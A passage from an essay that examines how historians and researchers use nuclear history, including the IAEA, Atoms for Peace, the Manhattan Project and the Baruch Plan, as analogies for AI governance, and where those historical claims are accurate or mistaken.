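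Wilson thinks this story is wrong or at least incomplete. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability. They then applied the idea flexibly, often to justify policies they wanted for other reasons. The same people advised the government, warned the public and worked for weapons makers. They consistently argued for more research and development and against disarmament, which they said would be impossible to verify and would give a dangerous advantage to whichever side rearmed first. Wilson remarks that this argument was very convenient for the organisations they represented.

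A convenient argument can still be correct, and inspectors might well have missed hidden bombs regardless of who paid the physicists who said so. Wilson's evidence is a reason to trust the experts' judgement less where others could not check it, as was often the case in nuclear strategy. In *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, Matias (2026) reports a naval officer's observation that governments depend heavily on speculative forecasts when weapons are rarely used.

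Matias retells Wilson's account of a 1968 *Scientific American* article in which the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin opposed a planned missile defence system. Later scientists took them as models of the independent expert, though both men had contracts with weapons makers when the article appeared. According to Wilson, their first draft had supported the system, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it.

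This shows that the two were less independent than their admirers believed, but it also complicates Wilson's argument, because they publicly opposed a weapon. Wilson answers that the experts favoured "development without deployment", which kept research funded even when nobody built the weapon. That fits the episode. But if supporting a weapon and opposing it both count as serving the contractors, it is hard to say what an independent expert would have done differently, short of calling for an end to the research. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was also a real restraint, even though research continued.

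Wilson's experts were natural and social scientists, so his findings apply to historians only by analogy. Few historians have contracts with missile companies, but some sell advice. Ferguson's firm, Greenmantle, has a commercial reason to say that applied history works, and the Hoover History Lab briefs investors. Readers of such work should know who else pays for it, though these ties don't show that the history is biased.

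Several people have compared Wilson's experts with today's experts on AI. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that he had "a hunch" that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential people of this kind. He added that the Cold War arrangements had been hidden from the public, and that it might take a future historian to understand the present ones. Matias, who studies the social effects of technology, suspects that people can stretch the meanings of "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as happened with "stability". He also suspects that some well-funded people who warn of future catastrophe want the influence and job security that nuclear experts had.

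Matias offers only a list of resemblances, without the private letters and financial records that Wilson had. The cases also differ because many AI experts openly work for AI companies, so the public can at least see that interest. To his credit, Matias declares his own interest. He wants governments, universities and auditing firms to pay for independent testing of AI, and says this is also a financial argument because it would create jobs for people like him. By his reasoning, everyone in the debate has something to gain, so showing that someone has an interest cannot settle who is right.

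The comparison is more useful when someone proposes a new role for experts. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to work with diplomats and military leaders on controlling military AI. They also note that arms manufacturers are forming partnerships with AI companies, so the people who understand the systems best may work for firms that sell those systems to armies, much as in the 1960s. Excluding these experts would leave negotiators ignorant of the technology. A government could instead require them to publish their contracts, and also appoint some experts without such contracts. Disclosure alone might not be enough, because in Wilson's account, as Matias summarises it, the experts turned even conflict-of-interest rules into protection from scrutiny.

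### If historians stay away

The usual reply to all three objections is Neustadt and May's premise that officials will use history anyway. Ponti writes that if historians stay out of policy debates, "the cherry-pickers will continue to do it for us". The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay makes a similar case and gives an example of useful service to policymakers. In the early 1960s the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to use for its nuclear deterrent, which caused a crisis between the two allies. John F. Kennedy asked Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong, because he wanted an explanation of his own government's failure rather than a precedent to justify a decision.

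The reply is strong against historians who want to abstain altogether, but weaker as a defence of any particular adviser, because a historian whom officials picked for agreeing with them may only make a bad argument more respectable. Cohen and Mandler give the example of Walt Rostow, an economic historian who held that all societies modernise through the same stages, and who became President Johnson's national security adviser and a firm supporter of the Vietnam War. In their view, he used long-term history to make propaganda for power. Rostow had published his theory before he entered the White House, so officials may have valued him because he already believed what they wanted to hear.

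Historians who stay in universities have incentives as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay complains that the profession sometimes shuns policy-relevant work and asks it to reward such work instead. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center claims that academic historians retreated into the past "in search of cover from the present". A young historian who needs a job must please other historians, who have their own politics and fashions. Guldi and Armitage unintentionally illustrate this when they cite the profession's broad agreement about the harm done by empires. They explain that many of these historians formed their views during the Vietnam War, as soldiers or protesters. Their conclusions may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't had similar experiences and trained and hired one another.

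In 2015 the historian Johann Neem, writing for the American Historical Association about a seminar on the *Manifesto*, agreed in part with both sides. He thought research becomes corrupt when historians aim it at immediate public ends, but that its value depends partly on the public taking it up. At the same seminar, Rosemarie Zagarri pointed out that historians of early America had changed how Americans understand their founding by writing about women, enslaved people and Native Americans, and that no one in government had asked them to. This kind of influence leaves historians free to choose their questions, but it takes decades, so it doesn't help an official who must decide within days.

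When historians advise policymakers, it matters a great deal whether anyone else can check the advice. The Conversation's *Does History Matter in Deciding Supreme Court Cases?* warns that "history-for-hire" in legal briefs can complicate a historian's incentives. But in court the other side can hire a historian too, as happened in a sex discrimination case against the retailer Sears in the 1980s. Loss found the error in *The History Manifesto* within weeks because the book included both the chart and the authors' reading of it. Outside readers can't check a confidential memorandum this way. Neustadt's report on Skybolt, for example, was not published until 1999, more than thirty years after Kennedy's death.

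## What comparisons between AI and nuclear technology get wrong

Anyone can check what researchers publish about AI and the atomic bomb, and there is now a good deal of it. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace". She kept those that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly used the nuclear past. She dropped any that made no recommendations about AI, or that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. That left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

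- The early years of a powerful technology. Toby Ord, for instance, studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project. He concluded that secrecy would not give the leading AI developer much time to work on safety before rivals caught up.
- International security and strategy, including attempts to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI.
- International institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
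- Safety regulation within one country, where researchers borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations and from the law on who pays for a nuclear accident.

Hatz defines the nuclear domain broadly enough to include a study of prestige in the space race. Her selection rule also tends to exclude writers who think the comparison worthless, since they are unlikely to have worked through a nuclear case and drawn recommendations from it. Her finding that researchers get a lot out of the comparison therefore partly reflects which researchers she included.

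### Objections about AI and objections about the past

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. The Agency promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the Agency as an example.

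Most critics of this idea reply that AI is a different sort of technology. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters politically mainly because of weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from one another, and AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold. Finally, a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees.

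The first difference is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how well governments can control advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn cite large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to reproduce the technology in time. That could still happen, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that a Huawei data centre running on the company's own chips had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but the estimate suggests that chips are harder to replace than Horowitz and Kahn imply.

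Horowitz and Kahn's third difference is partly a claim about the past, and it is too simple. If owning a bomb were all that counted, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had no reason to build tens of thousands of them. The claim is more plausible for a country's first acquisition, and Horowitz and Kahn do limit it to that case.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the Agency, makes a different complaint in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, arguing that people on both sides of this debate work with a simplified nuclear past. An engineer can help decide whether AI resembles uranium, but judging whether nuclear governance worked as its admirers and critics suppose requires knowing the history. The two complaints are easy to confuse because both warn that the analogy is misleading, but they can conflict, since a critic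 can make AI look exceptionally hard to govern by making the nuclear case look easier than it was.

### The line between peaceful and military uses

The clearest example of this is Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which compares the two technologies in two columns of ten entries each. It would easily pass Ernest May's test of three similarities and three differences. Klyman and Piliero's main argument against the analogy is that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and AI has none. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. They say neither has a peaceful purpose. The same AI system, by contrast, could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

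Röhrlich singles out this argument as an example of a simple analogy, though she doesn't name anyone who makes it. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where the line is. Governments drew that line through years of political, legal and technical bargaining; it wasn't determined by the technology.

Plenty of evidence supports Röhrlich. France reprocesses fuel from its power stations commercially, and many research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries eventually promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped the country's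 uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, and neither figure follows from physics. Klyman and Piliero's own evidence also fits Röhrlich's account better than theirs, because they describe the United States asking its partners to agree not to enrich uranium, a promise that would be unnecessary if the line between civilian and military use already existed.

The correction slightly improves the outlook for AI. If diplomats had to negotiate the nuclear line, the lack of a ready-made line in AI doesn't prove that they couldn't negotiate one. But the nuclear line could be based on a physical measurement. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and bomb-makers want it at around 90 per cent, far above what most power stations use. No comparable measurement separates a helpful AI model from a dangerous one. In one of the works in Hatz's review, Alan Hickey recommends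 making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspectors would have something to verify. This is a sensible response to the history, because the nuclear line also had to be negotiated.

### What Hiroshima changed

Klyman and Piliero end by saying that nuclear governance "was a response to the nuclear annihilation of Hiroshima and Nagasaki", and hope that AI governance will not need a similar catastrophe. Horowitz and Kahn also trace the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons to a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers". Hatz reports without comment the same contrast, between today's disagreements about AI and a "unified response" to Hiroshima, and attributes it to three of the 43 works she covers. One of the three is by Simon Chesterman, who proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

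Röhrlich calls this story too simple, and the dates support her. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All four governments knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and it seems mainly to have made them want a bomb too. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara expected as many as eight more countries to have nuclear weapons by 1973, and serious negotiations on a treaty to stop the spread began only in 1965. By then the Cuban missile crisis and the Chinese test had given Washington and Moscow more recent reasons to cooperate.

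In The Bowdoin Orient's interview *Reflections on science history* (2026), the historian David Hecht describes a campaign by scientists after the war to persuade Americans that the bomb was too dangerous to leave in national hands. The campaign frightened people, but most Americans decided that because the weapon was so terrible, their country should have more of them than anyone else. Hecht adds that fear played some part in later successes, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which governments accepted once they were satisfied that they could test underground instead.

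In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Michael Vermeer (2024) writes that nuclear technologies pose very high risks "on which all agree". His own summary of the history shows less agreement. American officials hoped to keep a monopoly, Congress in 1946 banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, and by the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade. Perhaps Vermeer means that everyone agreed the weapons were dangerous, which is true. But they did not agree on what to do about the danger, and a treaty depends on that agreement.

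The mistaken belief that Hiroshima produced nuclear governance could do practical harm, because people who hold it may expect the first large AI disaster to produce AI governance and put off the work until then. The nuclear record suggests that a disaster could just as well speed up the race to develop AI, with a treaty following some twenty years later. The record also weakens the common objection to AI agreements that governments don't yet agree about the risks, because governments in 1946 were in much the same position.

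### The Agency and Atoms for Peace

Röhrlich also points out that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. It is hard to find an AI proposal that contradicts this. Altman cited the Agency's creation as a success and Hassabis cited it as a guide, but neither is on record as saying that it was quick, so any mistake lies in omitting the date.

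The figure of a decade also depends on when one starts counting. A count from 1945 includes a failed American plan for international control and several years afterwards when little happened. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it existed by the summer of 1957, so one could fairly say it took less than four years. But the IAEA was weak in 1957. It gained the power to inspect all of a country's declared nuclear material with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it needed further powers in the 1990s after inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have this later version in mind, which took about half a century to develop.

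In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology and presented this as a way to spread its benefits and curb nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) quotes his hope that splitting the atom might unify a divided world. Röhrlich does not call this hope insincere, but she says Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, turn public attention from military to peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and put the United States in a position to shape the new order.

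Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, modelled an AI proposal on Eisenhower's speech. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with other countries, and withhold chips from those that refuse to join. Its opening paragraph describes the speech as an American offer to promote good uses and reduce risks, and does not mention publicity. O'Keefe does better on Röhrlich's other points. He says openly that he wants American leadership and that his plan would serve American security, and he warns that nuclear inspection protocols "took decades to evolve".

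O'Keefe doesn't mention that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, an omission that may matter more than Eisenhower's motives. Vermeer notes this effect, and adds that the program also produced much of the system that now restrains those weapons. India's reactor, for instance, used American heavy water. Any plan to share a technology with military uses carries this obvious danger. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept shared chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them, but he doesn't cite the precedent. Readers who knew about India would take his warning more seriously, because what he describes has already happened once.

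Other writers on AI include this part of the story. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the programme as Cold War strategy and acknowledges that it sped up proliferation in some cases. So not everyone who wants to borrow from the programme for AI governance gives the flattering version.

### The Manhattan Project

Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" invoke the American effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called for one in the 2010s, and a US government commission recommended a similar programme in 2024. When the Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" in 2025, ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* responded that the original was a warning about secrecy and nationalism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,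 predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that officials in Washington would be asking for an AI Manhattan Project by about 2026 or 2027.

Martin and Halina, two scholars of science, argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (August 2019) that the project was a triumph of engineering, though people remember it as a triumph of physics. Physicists had already worked out the structure of the atom and the principles of fission. The project had a clear goal, to pack enough of the right material into a small enough space, and its hardest problems were how to make the material and how to set it off. When the test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert, everyone involved knew they had succeeded. AI researchers had no settled theory of intelligence and no agreed test for whether they had built a system with general intelligence, so a crash programme to build one would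 be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project.

Ron Brachman, a former director of research on cognitive systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that building an AI system as competent as a three-year-old child would probably take a Manhattan Project. The comparison is plainly mistaken because nobody knew which principles such a system would use, so a large team of engineers would have had nothing to scale up.

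Martin and Halina exaggerate how complete the physics was when the Manhattan Project began. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction only in December 1942, after the project had started. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design they had planned, and the laboratory had to reorganise to develop a much more difficult one. Martin and Halina mention the plutonium problem but treat it as a matter of engineering. They also make a minor error in dating the discovery of the neutron to 1930 instead of 1932.

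Their history has held up better than their inference about AI. Since 2019 companies have spent enormous sums on larger systems without a settled theory of intelligence, and the systems have become vastly more capable. Engineers can sometimes scale up a method before anyone can explain why it works. The point about goals has held up better. People still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, and probably no single test will settle the question the way the Trinity test showed that the atomic bomb worked.

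Two more of their differences concern people. War and persecution had driven many of Europe's best physicists to America, where the government could gather them in one secret laboratory, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies. The bomb-makers also feared that Hitler would get there first, and Martin and Halina thought that worries about AI were not on that scale. This second difference has narrowed. Hecht quotes a newspaper columnist who said that the makers of both technologies saw the danger from the start but were desperate to beat their competitors. A government about to start a race might want to remember that the German bomb programme turned out to be nowhere near a weapon.

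### What the bomb cost and what AI costs

The remaining difference was funding. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, which Martin and Halina put at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. They wrote that no AI project came near this, and that only a wealthy state could fund one that did, probably only in wartime. They thought worldwide funding for AI might reach that amount over several decades.

This was a fair description of AI in 2019, though the part about wartime was already doubtful. The United States spent several times as much on the Apollo programme as on the bomb, after inflation, to beat the Soviet Union to the moon. The forecast has since proved wrong. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Epoch AI tracks the leading AI developers in its list of recent work and in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

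| Who spent it, and on what | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project, in total | About $30 billion in 2019 money, nearly $40 billion in 2026 money | 1942 to 1945 |
| Anthropic, on computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI, on computing | About $50 billion committed | 2026 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on all capital projects | $720–740 billion forecast | 2026 |

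At its current rate, Anthropic spends about as much in a year as the Manhattan Project did in total, and OpenAI plans to spend more. The four technology companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, about five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Some of that paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the AI developers use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to build new systems, so none of these figures is the cost of a single project in Martin and Halina's sense. But most of the money for the bomb also went into industrial plant, and the claim that AI spending is nowhere near the Manhattan Project's is wrong by any reasonable count.

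Measuring the cost as a share of the economy slightly strengthens Martin and Halina's case. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the bomb project's peak annual spending at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic spends but far less than the four large companies spend together.

If anything, the failure of this one argument removes a reason for a Manhattan Project for AI, because companies are already supplying the money that only a government could supply in 1942. A government could still add secrecy, compulsion and a single chain of command. Epoch AI's study estimates how much computing power a national project could buy, and deliberately leaves open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms. That is reasonable for an estimate of scale, but a historian would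 say that those features defined the Manhattan Project.

### Whether the electrical grid is a better comparison

Martin and Halina would rather compare AI to the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, began in private hands, and changed almost everything without a single dramatic moment. People argued for years about who should control the grid, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison would lead an official to ask about prices and access, which the comparison with the bomb does not bring up. In the early 1930s, about nine in ten American homes in towns had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms.

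But Martin and Halina list five differences between AI and the bomb and none between AI and the grid, even though AI and the grid also differ in large ways. An electricity company needs a wire to every customer, which gave it a local monopoly and made it easier to regulate, whereas anyone with the right hardware can run a copied AI model. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects to the comparison with electricity, arguing that AI is far more unknowable. The grid is a good guide to how AI might spread through the economy, but a poor one for predicting what happens if someone uses AI to build a weapon.

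Other critics of the nuclear analogy are also lenient towards the alternatives they propose. Klyman and Piliero suggest the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a possible model, and admit that it has no inspectorate. They don't mention that the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which work well, but mostly on problems where every country wants the same result, like preventing airliner crashes.

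### Whether the analogy needs accurate history

Hatz responds to people who reject the nuclear comparison because the technologies differ. She argues that researchers seldom use it to copy a policy directly. They use it for concepts to describe rivalry between states, for warnings about what not to do, and to widen the range of policies people will consider. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. A difference can even be useful, as when it reveals that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

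This answers Horowitz and Kahn quite well, but it doesn't answer Röhrlich, because a comparison that works despite differences between two technologies may still depend on an accurate account of one of them.

Of the things AI governance borrows from the nuclear era, concepts depend least on historical detail. Hatz's main example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Anyone can examine the logic of the new idea without knowing that history. But the borrowed name carries some reassurance from decades without a nuclear war, even though the mechanism is different. Mutual assured destruction threatened retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would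 stop a project before it succeeds. That is closer to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, which were acts of war.

Warnings drawn from nuclear history depend almost entirely on that history being accurate. Ord's warning about secrecy is a good one because Soviet spies did get the design of the plutonium bomb, and he would have no argument if they had failed. Klyman and Piliero's warning that nuclear-style controls cannot work for AI is much weaker because the hard line it relies on was negotiated. Klyman and Piliero also suggest that Washington share safety technology with Beijing, as it once shared with Moscow the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Jeffrey Ding, whose study is in Hatz's review, found that more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each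 side risked exposing its secrets. An official who knew only the example of the locks would underestimate how hard it is to share such technology.

People can imagine a world authority for AI without a precedent, but the 1940s make the idea harder to dismiss as naive, because serious people in power discussed international control of atomic energy. This is true however those discussions ended. But the precedent's effect depends on why people think the discussions happened. If they believe that Hiroshima united the world, they will conclude that bold proposals have to wait for a catastrophe, and the precedent will narrow their sense of what is possible.

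### How common the errors are

All this evidence comes from critiques of particular works. Röhrlich mostly describes arguments without naming the people who make them, and Martin and Halina wrote about a handful of speeches and articles from before 2020. Hatz read all 43 works to map how researchers use the nuclear past, not to check their accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit, so it is impossible to say whether a typical paper on AI and nuclear weapons contains several historical errors or none.

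Among these examples, the clearest statements about hard lines and a consensus after Hiroshima come from people who oppose the analogy, while O'Keefe, who builds on it, avoids most of the mistakes. A plausible reason is that a tidy account of the nuclear past helps critics show that AI is different. But half a dozen works are far too few to establish a pattern, and Chesterman, on Hatz's account, is an exception.

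Two historians could audit the 43 works without much difficulty. Working separately, they would list every factual claim about nuclear history and mark each as sound, disputed or wrong. They could then ask whether correcting a claim would change the work's recommendation. For O'Keefe it probably wouldn't. Klyman and Piliero would need another reason for thinking that AI is harder to control, and the ease of copying software is a good one.

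## What historians have contributed to AI governance

While Röhrlich corrects other people's nuclear analogies, some historians have drawn their own lessons for AI. The fullest example is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi, a historian at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford. It studies the attempt between 1944 and 1951 to bring atomic energy under international control.

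### The plan and its failure

The idea predates the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

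In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public electricity authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, led their consultants. The consultants did not think inspections alone would be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations body own every uranium mine and do all the work that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants around the world so that no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its soil. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which Oppenheimer hoped would be useless for bombs. Soon after the report came out, other scientists correctly criticised denaturing as impractical.

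Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, so he changed it. Under his version, private companies would keep more of the industry, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

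Baruch presented his plan in June 1946. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months. At the time, only the United States had any. Both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

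### How Zaidi and Dafoe drew their lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe begin with reasons to distrust the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies play a leading role in AI, and much more of the knowledge behind it is public. One government can detect another's nuclear tests from a distance but has no equally good way to detect progress in AI. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, whereas nobody can yet see a point at which better AI stops being useful to an army. The negotiators of 1946 had also just lived through a world war.

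Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as a single observation, or "n=1". They put little weight on the outcome, because one large shock might have changed it, and focus on the decisions along the way, including how officials responded to information and formed their beliefs. This is a good answer to the problem of contingency, because officials misread one another many times even though the plan failed only once. But these decisions don't provide many independent cases, because the same few people made most of them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, appears in the evidence for six of the nine lessons, so some apparent patterns in policymaking may be particular to him.

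They also admit that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so most of their lessons concern Americans.

| Lesson | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances. | The State Department sponsored the plan for a UN body to own the world's uranium mines. |
| People support or oppose control for different reasons, and they change their minds. | In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the war secretary, wanted to make the Soviet Union liberalise before any cooperation. By September he had dropped the demand. |
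| Control may need the support of "realists", who put national power first. | Truman let a proposal go to the UN but had lost interest by the middle of 1946. |
| Secrecy and security will play a central role. | News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support for international control. |
| Public opinion will have a powerful effect. | In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought it would soon get out anyway. |
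| Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them naive. | Oppenheimer drafted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". |
| Governments muddle through more than they follow a grand strategy. | Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. |
| Agreement on a workable scheme is difficult. | The Baruch Plan exposed Soviet secrets before it cost the United States anything. |
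| Attempts at cooperation carry risks. | Byrnes offended Britain and France by bargaining directly with Moscow. |

The body of the study includes a tenth lesson that is not in the list at the front, which is that even a preventive war can win support. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets got the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but Dwight Eisenhower was president by then.

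### Three lessons under examination

Stieb's complaint that lessons are either too specific to transfer or too general to be useful is a fair test for this list.

Zaidi and Dafoe give their most specific advice under the second lesson, where they suggest that anyone who wants an idealistic policy should look for officials near retirement. Stimson called for international control at a cabinet meeting just before he retired, and he may have wanted a legacy that carried little personal risk. Their other example is Byrnes, who they say was demoted in December 1945 and set up the Acheson-Lilienthal committee as one of his final acts. But he remained secretary of state until January 1947, a year after he created the committee. Baruch is a counterexample from the same episode, since he had no career left to protect and made the plan harsher. Stimson is the only remaining example, and Zaidi and Dafoe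 mention that he also changed his mind because he had become more afraid of the bomb.

The lesson on secrecy, by contrast, is close to banal as a headline, but the evidence behind it is much more useful. Groves decided who knew what, so he could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents lacked the facts. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected it much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point, and Truman believed Groves. Secrecy also misled the army's planners. In January 1946 they drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had only about seven even at the end of that year.

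An official could take a narrower lesson from this than the one on the list: a policy shouldn't be based on a secret estimate that only one office can check. This applies wherever somebody controls the information, whether in a government AI project or in a company that alone knows what its unreleased models can do. But openness isn't always better. In August 1945 Groves approved publishing an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that secrecy can help governments cooperate when the public would punish them for cooperating, as when Richard Nixon approached China.

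The eighth lesson, that agreement is difficult, is too general to be useful, because anyone planning an AI treaty already expects difficulty. But the discussion under it describes two obstacles that an adviser could look for. The first is agreeing on the order of the steps, since each step helps one side more than the other. The second is that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States where to aim its bombs. An adviser on AI could therefore ask whether a method of checking what a data centre is doing would also expose its trade secrets or weak points.

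The question is a good one, but it comes less from the events of 1946 than it seems to, because Zaidi and Dafoe credit the second obstacle to a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. The Baruch Plan is a vivid example of that theory, but one example adds little evidence for it.

### Whether a fairer plan would have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, Stalin was determined to build one, and the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Better policymaking in Washington would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe list a few changes that might have saved the plan, including equal military strength, leaders who cared far more about the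 distant future, and Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the word "overdetermined", since one man's death could easily have turned out differently. The judgement also depends most on Soviet intentions, which Zaidi and Dafoe know least about. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he said it forty years later. Still, the historians of Soviet policy whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite also think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control.

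Whether they are right affects a different lesson that other researchers have drawn from the same failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND paper on nuclear history and AI, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

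The Soviets really were suspicious, and in 1946 a physicist advising Gromyko's delegation wrote that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. But if Stalin would have refused every plan, a fairer one would have failed too, and the episode cannot show that fairness makes the difference. Offering fair terms is still sensible advice, because an unfair offer gives a reluctant government an excuse to refuse and may put off a willing one. Better evidence would have to come from agreements that succeeded.

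Boudreaux and colleagues discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that it became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained by keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean. This is plausible, but the treaty is an awkward example for their point about fairness. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to get them, and most of the world signed. Countries will evidently accept an unequal agreement if they get enough in return, such as help with nuclear power and the same promise from their neighbours.

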